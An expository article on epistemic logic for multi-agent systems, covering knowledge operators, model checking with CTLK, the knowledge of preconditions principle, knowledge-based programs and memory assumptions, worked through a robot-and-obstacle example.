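# Epistemic logic specifications for agents and their preservation under abstraction

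## How a formal model says what an agent knows

An epistemic specification is a requirement on what an agent in a computer system must know, must not know or must believe. A designer might require that a robot know the way ahead is clear before it drives off, or that it never come to know whether a visitor is in the building. Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, gives such requirements an exact meaning. The robot knows that an obstacle is far enough away if this is true in every situation in which the robot would have the same information, not only in the actual one. Changing the set of situations, or which of them the robot can tell apart, can therefore change what the robot knows, even if the robot and the obstacle stay exactly as they are. Engineers change both when they merge the states of a large system to get a model small enough to check.

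The idea of explaining knowledge through possible situations comes from philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* dates the formal study of knowledge to Georg Henrik von Wright's 1951 work, and treats Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) as the founding text of the possible-worlds account, in which an agent knows whatever holds in all the worlds compatible with its information. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, applied the account to networks of processors. Their "worlds" are moments in the possible executions of a system, and a processor considers another moment possible if its view is the same at both moments. Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi developed this into a textbook framework in *Reasoning about Knowledge* (1995), and *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern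 and colleagues, 1996) summarises it. Researchers still use this framework. For example, *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange* (2025), on how processors can agree when some of them are faulty, uses their semantics of knowledge.

Model checking turns these definitions into a test a computer can run. As Lomuscio and Penczek (2015) describe it in *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic*, an engineer represents the system S as a logical model M, writes the specification P as a formula φ, and has a program determine whether φ is true in M. A model checker covers all of the system's executions, whereas ordinary testing samples only some. Earlier attempts at verification tried to derive the specification from axioms describing the system, but that approach never caught on for concrete systems, partly because some of the logics are so complex.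 Halpern and Vardi proposed model checking instead in the early 1990s, and the first results on model checking knowledge over time that Lomuscio and Penczek know of date from 1999. Large systems are hard to check because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables in the program that describes the system. This "state explosion" is the reason for merging states.

### Local states, global states and runs

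The models that this field checks go by the name of interpreted systems. Cohen, Dam and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction in model checking multi-agent systems*, build one by giving each agent i four things:

- a set of local states, where a local state is everything available to the agent at a moment, such as its latest sensor reading and its memory;
- a set of actions;
- a protocol, which lists the actions the agent may take in each local state;
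- an update rule, which lists the local states the agent may pass into, given its present local state and the actions that all the agents take together.

The last two parts of the system are a set of initial states and a labelling that attaches atomic facts (such as "the distance is at least 3") to global states. A global state g is the tuple of all the local states at one moment, including the environment's. Cohen and colleagues leave out the environment to simplify the presentation and note that it is easy to add. Lomuscio and Penczek include it, with its own states, actions and protocol. It can be thought of as another agent, except that no formula refers to its knowledge.

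The system can step from g to g′ if there is a joint action, one action per agent, such that each agent's protocol permits its action in g and its update rule allows the move from its local state in g to its local state in g′. A run is an infinite sequence of such steps from an initial state. Every global state has at least one successor, so the sequence can always continue. A global state is reachable if some run passes through it. Many combinations of local states are unreachable and are ignored from here on.

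The example throughout is a small robot. An obstacle stands at distance d, a whole number from 0 to 9 that stays fixed for the whole run. At every step a sensor emits a reading r, also from 0 to 9, that differs from d by at most 1. The robot's local state is the latest reading, or "none" before the first one arrives, and its update rule replaces the old reading with the new one. It has two actions, *wait* and *go*, and its protocol is to go when r ≥ 4 and to wait otherwise. The model covers only the decision, not the drive, so *go* changes neither d nor the readings. There are ten initial states, one for each distance, all without a reading.

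There are 38 reachable states, ten of which are initial. In the other 28, a reading has arrived. Each of the distances 1 to 8 allows three readings, while distance 0 allows only 0 and 1 and distance 9 only 8 and 9, which gives 8 × 3 + 2 + 2 = 28.

### The truth condition for knowledge

Two reachable states g and g′ are indistinguishable for agent i, written g ~ᵢ g′, if agent i's local state is the same in both. The operator Kᵢ, "agent i knows that", then has this truth condition:

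Kᵢφ is true at g if and only if φ is true at every reachable state g′ with g ~ᵢ g′.

With only one agent, we can omit the subscript. The robot knows that d ≥ 3 if d ≥ 3 holds in every reachable state with the same latest reading. The whole calculation fits in a table.

| Latest reading r | Distances still possible | Reachable states | K(d ≥ 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 to 9 | 10 | false |
| 0 | 0, 1 | 2 | false |
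| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 3 | false |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | false |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | false |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 3 | true |
| 5 | 4, 5, 6 | 3 | true |
| 6 | 5, 6, 7 | 3 | true |
| 7 | 6, 7, 8 | 3 | true |
| 8 | 7, 8, 9 | 3 | true |
| 9 | 8, 9 | 2 | true |

If the reading r is 1 or more, the smallest possible distance is r − 1, which is at least 3 exactly when r ≥ 4. If the reading is 0 or there is no reading, the distance could be 0. So the robot knows that the obstacle is at distance 3 or more, written K(d ≥ 3), exactly when r ≥ 4, and its protocol has it go in exactly those states.

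The obstacle is at distance 3 or more in 27 of the 38 states, but the robot knows this in only 17 of them. In seven of the other ten, the robot has no reading. In the remaining three, the obstacle is at distance 3 with a reading of 2 or 3, or at distance 4 with a reading of 3, and the robot cannot rule out that the obstacle is closer than 3.

What the robot knows depends on the model's assumptions about the sensor as much as on the reading. If the sensor were exact, a reading of 3 would be enough for K(d ≥ 3). If it could err by 2, the robot would need a reading of 5. *The complexity of approximations for epistemic synthesis* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2016) varies the sensor's accuracy in a puzzle with two robots on a track numbered 0 to 10. One of the robots has to move until it knows that its position is at least 2. With an exact sensor, it can halt at a reading of 2. With an error of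 up to 1, the paper's solution has it halt at a reading of 3, 4 or 5. An engineer who assumes the sensor is more accurate than it is will conclude that the robot knows things it does not, and checking against that model will not reveal the mistake.

The protocol also affects what an agent knows, because it helps determine which states are reachable. In a puzzle related to the running example, from *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), a robot starts at position 0 of an endless track and should stop in the goal region {2, 3, 4}. Its sensor errs by at most 1, and the environment may push it forward one position at a time until it halts. A reading of 4, taken alone, is compatible with positions 3, 4 and 5, and 5 is outside the region, so the robot would seem not to know that it has arrived. But in the published solution the robot halts on any reading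 of 3 or more. Every possible reading at position 4 is at least 3, so the robot never reaches position 5. The truth condition for knowledge therefore excludes that state, and the robot does know that it is in the goal region. *Theory Robot*, a machine-checked treatment of the same puzzle in the Archive of Formal Proofs, starts instead from the rule "halt when you know you are in the goal region" and, for a robot that uses a clock and its current reading, arrives in effect at the same threshold of 3.

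Huang and van der Meyden point out a circularity in which knowledge determines actions and actions in turn affect knowledge. The running example is designed to avoid this. Its obstacle never moves, so the 38 states are the same whatever the robot does. The protocol is therefore not the cause when merging later changes what the robot knows.

### Why knowledge of this kind obeys S5

The operator K obeys a set of laws called S5. Halpern and Moses list four axioms and a rule, and prove that knowledge based on an agent's view satisfies them all. The proof relies only on the fact that "has the same local state as" is an equivalence relation, meaning that every state is related to itself, the relation holds in both directions, and two states related to a third are related to each other. The relation therefore divides the reachable states into classes, one for each local state the agent can be in.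 The rows of the table are the robot's classes.

*The agent knows only truths* (Kφ → φ). Kφ means that φ holds in every state where the agent has the same local state as in the present one. The present state is one of these, so φ holds there too.

*The agent knows what it knows* (Kφ → KKφ). Suppose φ holds at every state in the present class. These states all have the same class, so Kφ is true at each of them, which is what KKφ means.

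*The agent knows what it does not know* (¬Kφ → K¬Kφ). If Kφ is false, then φ fails at some state h in the current class. Every state in the class is indistinguishable from h, so Kφ is false at all of them, and so K¬Kφ is true. With a reading of 3, the robot does not know that d ≥ 3, and it knows that it does not know this.

The other axiom and the rule hold because K means "in all states of the class". If the agent knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ, it knows ψ; and it knows every formula that is true at all reachable states. Together they make the agent a perfect reasoner. This is more plausible for a machine with a small processor if knowledge is understood as external, the term Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986) use in *What Can Machines Know?*. A designer reasoning about the system ascribes such knowledge to a process based on its local state, but the process cannot use it to answer questions.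 Halpern and Moses also stress that a processor need not be aware of its knowledge or compute anything to obtain it. In their extreme example, a processor that has the same view at all times cannot distinguish any point of the system from another, but still "knows" every fact that is true at all points.

The robot in the running example is a smaller case of the same thing. It stores a digit rather than the sentence "d ≥ 3", and its knowledge lies in how that digit relates to the 38 reachable states. "Know" can also be read in other ways. Halpern and Moses mention one in which a processor knows a fact only if the fact appears explicitly in a designated part of its storage. Belief is different again, because an agent can believe something false, so the first law fails for belief.

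### Knowledge over time

A specification usually concerns a whole run and not a single state, so it needs temporal operators as well. The usual choice is branching time, in which several continuations may lead on from the same state. Three operators do most of the work:

- AX φ: on all paths from here, φ holds at the next step.
- AG φ: on all paths from here, φ holds now and always.
- AF φ: on all paths from here, φ holds now or at some later point.

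The formula A(φ U ψ) means that on all paths, φ holds until ψ does, and ψ does hold at some point. Replacing A with E changes "on all paths" to "on some path", so EF φ means that φ holds at some point on some path. Lomuscio and Penczek call the logic that combines this branching-time logic, CTL, with the knowledge operators CTLK. Its formulas can nest knowledge and temporal operators in any order. A formula is true of a system if it is true at all the initial states, so a requirement that should hold throughout a run must begin with AG.

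The robot satisfies AG(r ≥ 4 → K(d ≥ 3)), as the table shows. If the obstacle is at 5 or beyond, AX K(d ≥ 3) is true at the start, because the first reading will be at least 4. If the obstacle is at 4, the formula is false, because the sensor may emit a 3. Even the weaker AF K(d ≥ 3) is false in that case, because nothing in the model prevents the sensor from emitting 3 forever. A designer who considers this behavior unrealistic has to add an assumption about the sensor to the model.

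The robot can also lose knowledge. If the obstacle is at 3 and the sensor reads 4, the robot knows that d ≥ 3. If the next reading is 2, the robot no longer knows this, because it has overwritten its only record of the 4. A robot with more memory would have a richer local state and would still know that d ≥ 3.

One fragment of CTLK matters more than the rest for the question of merging. In ACTLK, negation may stand only in front of atomic facts, and the only path quantifier is "on all paths". Cohen and colleagues define its formulas by the grammar

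φ ::= p | ¬p | φ ∧ φ | φ ∨ φ | Kᵢφ | AX φ | A(φ U φ) | A(φ R φ)

where p is any atomic fact. The operator R, "releases", is a partner to "until": A(φ R ψ) means that on all paths ψ holds up to and including the moment when φ first holds, and for ever if φ never does. The other two temporal operators come for free, since AF φ is A(true U φ) and AG φ is A(false R φ). A typical formula of the fragment is AG(sent → AF KᵢKⱼ sent), where "sent" stands for "i has sent j the message". It requires that whenever i sends the message, i eventually knows that j knows it. Huang and van der Meyden use essentially the same fragment and describe it as the one in which A and K occur only in positive position.

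It is easy to misjudge which side of the line a requirement falls on. The robot's protocol goes with two facts, both true:

- AG(r ≥ 4 → K(d ≥ 3)): whenever the robot goes, it knows the obstacle is at 3 or beyond.
- AG(K(d ≥ 3) → r ≥ 4): whenever it knows this, it goes.

An implication "if φ then ψ" is shorthand for "not φ, or ψ". In the upper formula, the negation applies to the atomic fact r ≥ 4, so the formula belongs to ACTLK. The lower formula is outside ACTLK because the negation applies to K(d ≥ 3). Any requirement that an agent *not* know something is also outside ACTLK. Cohen and colleagues use a matching between systems, called simulation, to prove that every ACTLK formula true of a merged system is true of the original. Their proof does not extend to formulas with K under a negation.

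### What a group knows

With more than one agent, "the group knows φ" can mean several things, which Halpern and Moses arrange in a hierarchy. Distributed knowledge, D φ, is near the bottom and means that someone who had all the members' information would know φ. Formally, φ must hold in every reachable state that *no* member can tell apart from the present one. E φ is higher up and means that everyone knows φ. Common knowledge, C φ, is at the top and means that everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

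Two robots face the same obstacle, and each sees only the reading from its own sensor, which is off by at most 1. If the first robot's reading is 4 and the second's is 6, the first knows that the distance d is 3, 4 or 5, and the second knows that it is 5, 6 or 7. Neither knows d, but they have distributed knowledge that d = 5, because 5 is the only distance consistent with both readings.

Now suppose that both read 6. Both know that d ≥ 3. Each also knows that the other knows it, since a distance of 5, 6 or 7 gives the other robot a reading of at least 4. But the first robot does not know that the second knows that the first knows it. The first cannot exclude that d = 5 and the second has a reading of 4. A second robot with a reading of 4 cannot exclude that d = 3 and the first has a reading of 2, in which case the first would not know that d ≥ 3. So the robots do not have common knowledge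 that d ≥ 3. Halpern and Moses characterise C φ as true at a state if and only if φ is true at every state reachable by a finite chain of links, where each link joins two states that some member cannot tell apart. Here such chains connect every distance to every other, so the robots' only common knowledge about the distance is that it lies between 0 and 9.

Common knowledge is generally hard to attain. Halpern and Moses show that if two generals can communicate only through messengers who may get lost, they can never gain common knowledge of an attack, and no correct protocol will ever have them attack together. *Common knowledge revisited* proposes avoiding such results by using a coarser model of time or by requiring a weaker form of coordination. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) uses a notion of common knowledge that can arise in changing situations where the traditional one does not.

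### The robot with a visitor in the building

So far the robot knows only what a designer would want it to know. A second version adds a fact that it perhaps should not learn. The environment now also holds a visitor bit b, which is 1 if a visitor is in the building and 0 if not. Like d, b keeps its value for the whole run. The robot has an extra memory cell m, which starts empty. At every step a badge reader may copy b into m or do nothing. Once m has a value it keeps it, since b never changes. The sensor and the protocol are as before.

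The robot's local state is now the pair (r, m). The larger system has 132 reachable states. Of these, 20 are initial states, one for each combination of the ten distances and the two values of b. The other 112 are reached after the first step, when there are 28 combinations of distance and reading, each with two possible values of b and a memory cell that is either empty or equal to b (28 × 2 × 2 = 112).

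The robot's knowledge of the obstacle has not changed. Because b and m carry no information about d, K(d ≥ 3) still holds exactly when r ≥ 4. The robot knows that the visitor bit b is 1 when m = 1, and that it is 0 when m = 0. When m is empty, the robot does not know the value of b, because for every distance and reading there are reachable states with m empty in which b = 1 and others in which b = 0.

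The robot learns nothing about b from an empty cell because the badge reader is allowed to do nothing. If the reader instead always copied a 1 at the first step and never copied a 0, an empty cell after that step would mean that b = 0, and the robot would know there was no visitor even though nothing had been written to its memory. But the reader as defined may copy b at the first step, and the robot then knows its value, so the system violates the requirement AG(¬K(b = 1) ∧ ¬K(b = 0)) that the robot never know whether there is a visitor.

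## Requirements on knowledge and requirements on action

A designer can require, without mentioning knowledge, that the robot not go unless the obstacle is at distance 3 or more. Let "go" be an atomic fact that holds in the states where the robot's protocol has it go, which are those with r ≥ 4. The requirement is then AG(go → d ≥ 3). For this robot, the epistemic counterpart AG(go → K(d ≥ 3)) is no stricter, although one might expect it to rule out cases where the robot goes without knowing the distance and is right by luck. The reason is general enough that designers can leave K out of many specifications. Other epistemic requirements have no such counterpart without K.

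### Four kinds of epistemic requirement

Some requirements make knowledge a condition for acting, as AG(go → K(d ≥ 3)) does. *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (Moses, 2016) gives the example of a cash machine that may pay only customers with good credit. Alice has plenty of money in her account, but the machine cannot reach the rest of the bank when she tries to withdraw some. It refuses because it does not know that her credit is good.

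Other requirements have the form AF K φ, which means that an agent must eventually know φ. In another of Moses's examples, each agent in a network starts with a number, and Agent 1 has to print the largest of these numbers and nothing else. At some point Agent 1 must therefore know, for some number c, that the maximum is c. How much it needs to hear depends on the protocol and the network. If every agent passes on the larger of its own number and the number it received, one message from a neighbour can be enough. But if Agent 1 cannot rule out that the network has further agents, it may not know the maximum even after hearing every number in the network.

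Under a privacy requirement, an agent must not know certain facts. For the robot and the visitor, the formula is AG(¬K(b = 0) ∧ ¬K(b = 1)). Another well-known example is David Chaum's dining cryptographers protocol, the starting point of *Epistemic Model Checking for Knowledge-Based Program Implementation* (Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden, 2010). Three cryptographers learn that either one of them or the US National Security Agency (NSA) has paid for their dinner. Each pair of neighbours tosses a coin that only those two can see. Each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins they can see are the same or different, but a cryptographer who paid announces the opposite. Every coin affects two announcements, so the number of "different" announcements is even if the NSA paid and odd if a cryptographer paid. The cryptographers must come to know whether the NSA paid, but if one of them paid,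 the other two must never know which one.

An agent may also have to know what another agent knows. *Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs* (Knapp, Mühlberger and Reus, 2023) gives the example of a sender S that must get a bit to a receiver R over a channel that can lose messages in both directions. S keeps sending until K_S K_R bit is true, meaning that S knows that R knows the value of the bit. Receiving an acknowledgement gives S this knowledge, because R acknowledges only once it knows the bit. But R never finds out whether an acknowledgement arrived, so K_R K_S K_R bit stays false and R may go on acknowledging forever.

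### From a condition on an action to a condition on knowledge

Suppose that the robot's local state alone determines whether it goes, and that AG(go → d ≥ 3) is true. Then AG(go → K(d ≥ 3)) is also true, as the following steps show.

1. Take any reachable state g in which the robot goes.
2. Take any reachable state g′ that the robot cannot distinguish from g. Its local state is the same in both.
3. The local state determines whether the robot goes, so the robot also goes in g′.
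4. Since g′ is reachable, the action requirement applies to it, and d ≥ 3 holds in g′.
5. This argument works for every g′ indistinguishable from g. So d ≥ 3 holds in all of them, which is exactly the condition for K(d ≥ 3) to be true at g.

The converse is immediate, because whatever the robot knows is true. The two requirements therefore hold in exactly the same systems.

The proof excludes luck because the action requirement covers every run. Suppose an engineer lowers the robot's threshold to 3. At a reading of 3, the obstacle may be at distance 2, 3 or 4, so the robot does not know that d ≥ 3. Both AG formulas are now false, but going at this reading violates the action requirement only at distance 2, while it violates the knowledge requirement at all three distances. A model checker could therefore return a counterexample to the epistemic formula that is a run in which the robot goes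 and the obstacle is far enough away.

Moses calls the general result the knowledge of preconditions principle: if φ is a necessary condition for an agent's action, then so is the agent's knowing φ. Here "necessary" means that φ holds at every point of the system where the agent performs the action. The theorem requires the action to be "conscious", which means only that the agent's local state determines whether it performs the action. If an agent follows a deterministic protocol and moves at every step, all its actions are conscious. The theorem does not depend on the shape of the network, or on whether agents communicate by messages or shared memory. Moses also applies the idea to a jellyfish that never stings its own flesh. The cell that fires the sting has to know that it is not touching the jellyfish's body.

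If a scheduler decides when an agent gets to move, the agent's local state no longer determines when it acts, so the theorem as stated does not cover asynchronous systems. Moses notes that variants do. *Communication Modalities* (2024) points out a further assumption, that all agents know the protocols in advance. "Byzantine" agents, which can deviate from their protocols in any way, undermine this assumption. If a faulty robot may go at any reading, AG(go → d ≥ 3) is false and the principle cannot be applied.

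### When the agent acts at random

If the robot tosses a coin whenever its reading is 3 and goes only when the coin lands heads, the third step of the proof fails, because the robot may go in g and wait in g′. The conclusion still holds for a fact such as d ≥ 3, because the coin could also have landed heads in g′ with the obstacle in the same place. If the obstacle is at 2 in g′, there is then a run in which the robot goes at distance 2, so the action requirement is false.

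The conclusion fails for facts that depend on the toss. For example, "the robot goes" is trivially a necessary condition for going, but the robot does not know before the toss that it will go. If the robot stores the result of the toss before acting, its local state again determines the action, and the principle applies.

Zamir and Moses (2020), in *Probably Approximately Knowing*, extend the principle to requirements that need to hold only with some probability. They assume that the agent knows the time and performs the action at most once in a run. They also assume that, given the agent's local state, whether φ holds is independent of whether the agent acts. This holds if the local state determines the action, or if φ depends only on what has happened so far. The agent's degree of belief in φ is the probability of φ given its local state. Under these assumptions, the probability that φ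 holds when the agent acts equals the agent's average degree of belief in φ when it acts. If that probability is 1, the agent must be certain of φ every time it acts, which recovers the original principle.

At lower probabilities, an agent can satisfy the requirement and still sometimes act against its own information. In Zamir and Moses's example, Alice and Bob are supposed to fire together. If Alice has the signal to go, she sends Bob two messages. Bob sends back a Yes or a No, then fires if at least one of her messages arrived. Alice fires even if his answer is No. Each message gets lost with probability 0.1, so Bob fires with probability 0.99, which satisfies a requirement of 0.95.

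| What Alice hears | Probability | Her belief that Bob fires |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.891 | 1 |
| nothing | 0.1 | 0.99 |
| No | 0.009 | 0 |

Her average belief is 0.891 + 0.099 = 0.99, which agrees with the theorem. But she fires even after a No, when she is certain that Bob will not fire. If she didn't fire in that case, the probability that Bob fires when she does would rise to about 0.999.

Zamir and Moses also prove a limit on how often an agent can act on weak belief. If φ holds with probability at least 1 − ε² when the agent acts, then with probability at least 1 − ε its belief in φ is at least 1 − ε. A requirement of 0.99 therefore guarantees a belief of at least 0.9 in at least 90% of the cases in which the agent acts. However, the agent's belief can be below the required threshold itself in most cases. One system from their construction satisfies a requirement of 0.95 although the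 agent's belief is just under 0.95 in 99% of the runs and 1 in the rest.

### Requirements that actions cannot replace

The equivalence does not always hold, as two versions of the robot with the visitor show. In one version, the badge reader always copies the visitor bit b into the robot's memory cell at the first step; in the other, it never does. The possible distances, visitors, readings and choices between *wait* and *go* are the same in both versions, so any formula without K that mentions only these has the same truth value in both. But the robot remains ignorant of b only in the version without copying, and it comes to know b, AF(K(b = 0) ∨ K(b = 1)), only in the version with copying, so no requirement on the robot's actions can express either condition.

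To replace the ignorance requirement with a rule about the memory cell, a designer would first have to work out every way the cell can carry information. A rule against storing a 0 is not enough, because the reader that always copies a 1 but never a 0 obeys it and still lets the robot learn from an empty cell that b = 0. Ignorance requirements are also the ones that can appear true when they are false if states are merged.

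Requirements on actions imply that an agent eventually gains knowledge if they require it to eventually do something that depends on that knowledge. Agent 1 in the network must eventually print a number and may print only the maximum, so by the principle it must eventually know the maximum. So far, nothing requires the robot to eventually go, so it can satisfy AG(go → d ≥ 3) by always waiting, without learning anything about the obstacle.

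Nested knowledge can also follow from requirements on actions. For example, the two robots face the same obstacle, each with its own sensor. The first goes at a reading of 4 or more, and the second may go only if the first goes at the same moment. By the principle, the second must know that the first is going. Since the first goes only when it knows that d ≥ 3, the second must also know that the first knows this. The second robot therefore needs a reading of at least 6, because at a reading of 5 the obstacle could be at 4 and the first robot's reading could be 3.

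Moses proves a general version for sequences of actions in which each agent may act only after the previous agent has acted. If the agents remember their own actions and the first action's precondition stays true once true, then every agent must know that its predecessor knew, and so on back to that precondition. But if a sender does nothing differently after an acknowledgement, a designer who wants K_S K_R bit has to write it into the specification.

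The specification becomes much harder to meet if neither robot may go without the other. Moses shows that agents whose actions can only occur together need common knowledge of every precondition. The two robots never have common knowledge that d ≥ 3, so they can satisfy the specification only by never going.

Accepting a small probability of failure makes coordination possible again. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr, Rajsbaum and a co-author, 2026) studies an algorithm by George Varghese and Nancy Lynch for processes that have to agree within R rounds although messages may get lost. One process draws a random number from 1 to R and attaches it to its messages. Each process also tracks its "information level", which the paper shows corresponds to a finite level of "everyone knows that everyone knows". The processes can disagree only if the random number matches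 one particular level, which happens with probability at most 1/R. More rounds allow more levels of nested knowledge and so a smaller chance of disagreement, although the processes never attain common knowledge.

### Why one run cannot settle what an agent knows

A single recorded run can refute an action requirement, for example if the robot goes even once while the obstacle is at 2. The robot's knowledge, however, depends on runs that did not happen. Suppose the obstacle is at 4 and the sensor emits 3 at every step, so the robot always waits. In the original environment, the robot never learns that d ≥ 3, because the sensor can also emit 3 when the obstacle is at 2.

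If the robot is instead in a corridor with a hole in the floor at distance 2, no obstacle can stand there, but all the other distances from 0 to 9 remain possible. The same run can occur, with the same obstacle, readings and actions. But a reading of 3 now leaves only distances 3 and 4, so the robot knows that d ≥ 3 from its first reading onwards. Someone who watched only this run could not tell which environment the robot was in, and so could not tell what it knew.

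Moses makes the same point with the example of a message from Alice that reaches Bob after one step. When it arrives, Alice knows that Bob has it if every message takes exactly one step, but not if messages can get lost, even though the run is the same in both cases.

Logs of several runs can show that an agent does *not* know something. If one log contains a reading of 3 at distance 4 and another a reading of 3 at distance 2, the robot does not know that d ≥ 3 in either state. To show that an agent does know a fact, a tester must establish that the fact is true in every reachable state where the agent has the same local state. Logs alone cannot establish this, especially for a language model, whose possible inputs nobody can list.

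### Programs that test for knowledge

An action requirement can ensure that the robot goes only if it knows that d ≥ 3. A designer may also want it to go whenever it knows this, since a robot that always waits is safe but useless. Knowledge-based programs express both demands by using a knowledge formula as a test:

if K(d ≥ 3) then *go* else *wait*

The designer specifies what information the robot needs but not which sensor readings provide it. If the sensor changes, the program can stay the same while its implementation changes.

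A computer cannot run such a program directly, because its meaning is circular. Whether K(d ≥ 3) is true depends on the set of all runs, and the program's own tests help determine that set. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden therefore treat the program as a specification. An ordinary program implements it by replacing each knowledge test with a test on the agent's local state. Whenever the program uses the replacement test, that test must be true exactly when the knowledge formula is true in the system that the ordinary program generates. For the robot, r ≥ 4 can replace K(d ≥ 3). To check this, a model checker has to verify both AG(r ≥ 4 → K(d ≥ 3)) and AG(K(d ≥ 3) → r ≥ 4), and the second formula is not in ACTLK.

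The circularity causes no problem in the running example, but it matters for the robot on the endless track, which should stop in the region {2, 3, 4}. Its knowledge-based program is "halt when you know that you are in the goal region". If the robot has no clock and its local state is just its latest reading, halting at any reading of 3 or more implements this program. Halting only at a reading of 3 also implements it. A robot that does this can read 2 at position 2, 4 at position 3 and 5 at position 4, and so reach position 5 without halting. It therefore cannot know from a reading of 4 that it is in the region. Each robot halts exactly when it knows that it is in the region, but the two know different things at a reading of 4 because they respond to that reading differently.

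A robot that halts only when its reading is 3 may never stop. In *A Program Refinement Framework Supporting Reasoning about Knowledge and Time*, Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Moses (2000) rule this out by also requiring that the robot eventually stop. They derive the test "reading greater than 2".

A clock also removes the ambiguity. The robot moves at most one position per step, so up to time 4 it cannot be beyond position 4. If it gets a reading of 3 or more during that time, it knows that it is in the region and halts. It therefore never moves past position 4, at time 4 or later. The robot's knowledge at any time then depends only on what could have happened up to that time, which its earlier tests have already determined.

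In *Knowledge-based programs*, Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1997) point out that a knowledge-based program may describe no system, one system or many, and give a condition that guarantees exactly one. Knapp and colleagues explain that programs meet this condition if all agents can tell the time from their local states. In one of their examples without a clock, an agent cannot see a variable x that starts at 0. The agent may set x to 3 if it knows that x ≠ 1, and to 1 if it knows that x ≠ 3. This program describes one system in which x can become 3 but never 1, and another in which x can become 1 but never 3.

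A program whose only rule is "set x to 1 if you know that x ≠ 1" has no consistent interpretation. If x never became 1, the agent would know this and set x to 1, but if x could become 1, the agent would not know that x ≠ 1 and so would never set it. Knapp and colleagues detect such problems by computing which states the program must reach and which it cannot reach. If these two calculations leave a state undecided, the program's meaning remains undetermined.

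Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden find implementations by guessing a test and correcting it. Suppose an engineer guesses that the robot knows d ≥ 3 exactly when r ≥ 5. The model checker returns a run with a reading of 4, in which the robot knows d ≥ 3 but the test is false. The engineer adds r = 4 to the test, and the next check succeeds. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden applied this method to a protocol for anonymous broadcasting based on the dining cryptographers. They found unexpected situations in which agents could detect that their messages had collided. In other situations, the protocol ended with an agent unsure whether its message had got through. Huang and van der Meyden turn the search for an implementation into a sequence of model checking problems.

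Exact tests for knowledge can take a great deal of computation. Engelhardt and colleagues therefore also allow tests that are sound but incomplete. The agent knows the fact whenever such a test is true, but may also know it when the test is false. The engineer's first guess, r ≥ 5, is such a test. A robot that uses it still satisfies AG(go → K(d ≥ 3)), but waits unnecessarily at a reading of 4.

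## What the agent remembers and what checking costs

So far, the robot's local state has held only its latest reading, because its update rule overwrites the previous reading. A robot with the same sensor and a longer memory can know more, but it is harder to check, and for some specifications no checking algorithm exists.

### Three assumptions about memory

Engelhardt, Gammie and van der Meyden, in *Model Checking Knowledge and Linear Time*, start from what an agent can observe at each moment and turn these observations into a local state in three ways:

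- *Current observation only*: the local state is what the agent observes now.
- *Clock*: the local state is the current observation together with the time, counted in steps from the start of the run.
- *Perfect recall*: the local state is the whole sequence of observations so far.

The truth condition for K is the same, except that it compares moments in runs instead of global states. Two runs can pass through the same global state at different times or after different observations, and an agent with a clock or a memory may be able to tell these moments apart.

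Suppose the obstacle is at distance 3 and the sensor emits 2 and then 4.

| Assumption | Local state after two steps | Distances still possible |
|---|---|---|
| current observation only | 4 | 3, 4, 5 |
| clock | time 2, reading 4 | 3, 4, 5 |
| perfect recall | none, 2, 4 | 3 |

The reading of 2 is consistent with distances 1, 2 and 3, and the reading of 4 with 3, 4 and 5. Only 3 is in both sets, so a robot that remembers both readings knows the exact distance. The clock gives the robot no further information here, because the sensor can emit the same readings at any time from the first step on.

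A clock does help a robot that moves. Gammie and van der Meyden's *MCK* describes a version of the earlier robot on a track that should stop in the region {2, 3, 4}. This version advances exactly one position per step until its sensor reads 3 or more, and then it halts. If the robot uses only its current observation, it still knows that it is in the region exactly when the reading is at least 3. This is false with perfect recall, because after two steps the robot must be at position 2, so it knows that it has arrived even if the sensor reads 1. It only has to count its observations to work this out, so a clock would be enough.

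If the robot may also stay in place at a step, as in the earlier version, counting is no longer enough, but memory still helps. If the robot reads 3 after two steps, it can only be at position 2, and it halts there. The next reading may be 1, but a robot that remembers the 3 still knows where it is.

An agent with perfect recall as defined above can tell the time from the length of its observation sequence. The *MCK 1.1.0 User Manual* (2014), for a model checker from the University of New South Wales, also describes an asynchronous version that merges consecutive identical observations into one. The agent then remembers what it saw and in what order, but not for how long.

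### What a log can give away

If the robot uses only its current observation, it never knows the exact distance, because every reading leaves at least two possibilities. The ignorance requirement AG ¬K(d = 3) is therefore true. With perfect recall it is false, because a robot that remembers the readings 2 and 4 knows that the distance is 3. An engineer might prove the requirement for a robot that stores a single digit, and a colleague might later switch on logging to find a fault. Logging doesn't change the sensor or the robot's behaviour, but anyone who can read the log may now know the distance.

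In some designs, a robot that keeps a log learns the secret in every run. Suppose the badge reader sends the robot a random bit at the first step. At the second step it sends the same bit if there is no visitor and the opposite bit if there is one, and after that it sends nothing. Each bit on its own is compatible with both possibilities, so a robot without memory never learns whether there is a visitor, even if it has a clock. A robot that logs both bits can find out by comparing them.

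In general, extra memory can only add knowledge of this kind. If the agent's memory does not affect its actions, the runs stay the same, and more memory splits the agent's classes of indistinguishable moments into smaller ones. Kφ requires φ to hold throughout a class, and what holds throughout a class also holds throughout each of its parts. Applying this argument from the innermost K outwards shows that a formula with no K under a negation stays true when the agent gains memory. If K occurs only under negations, the formula stays true when the agent loses memory. Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Yu (2020), in *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic under Bounded Recall*, prove a related result for agents that remember a fixed number of past observations.

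It is therefore safest to check a knowledge requirement assuming only the memory the agent is certain to have, and an ignorance requirement assuming perfect recall. Engelhardt and colleagues also consider perfect recall the most appropriate assumption for security analyses, and Belardinelli and colleagues note that such analyses normally assume an intruder who remembers every message she has observed.

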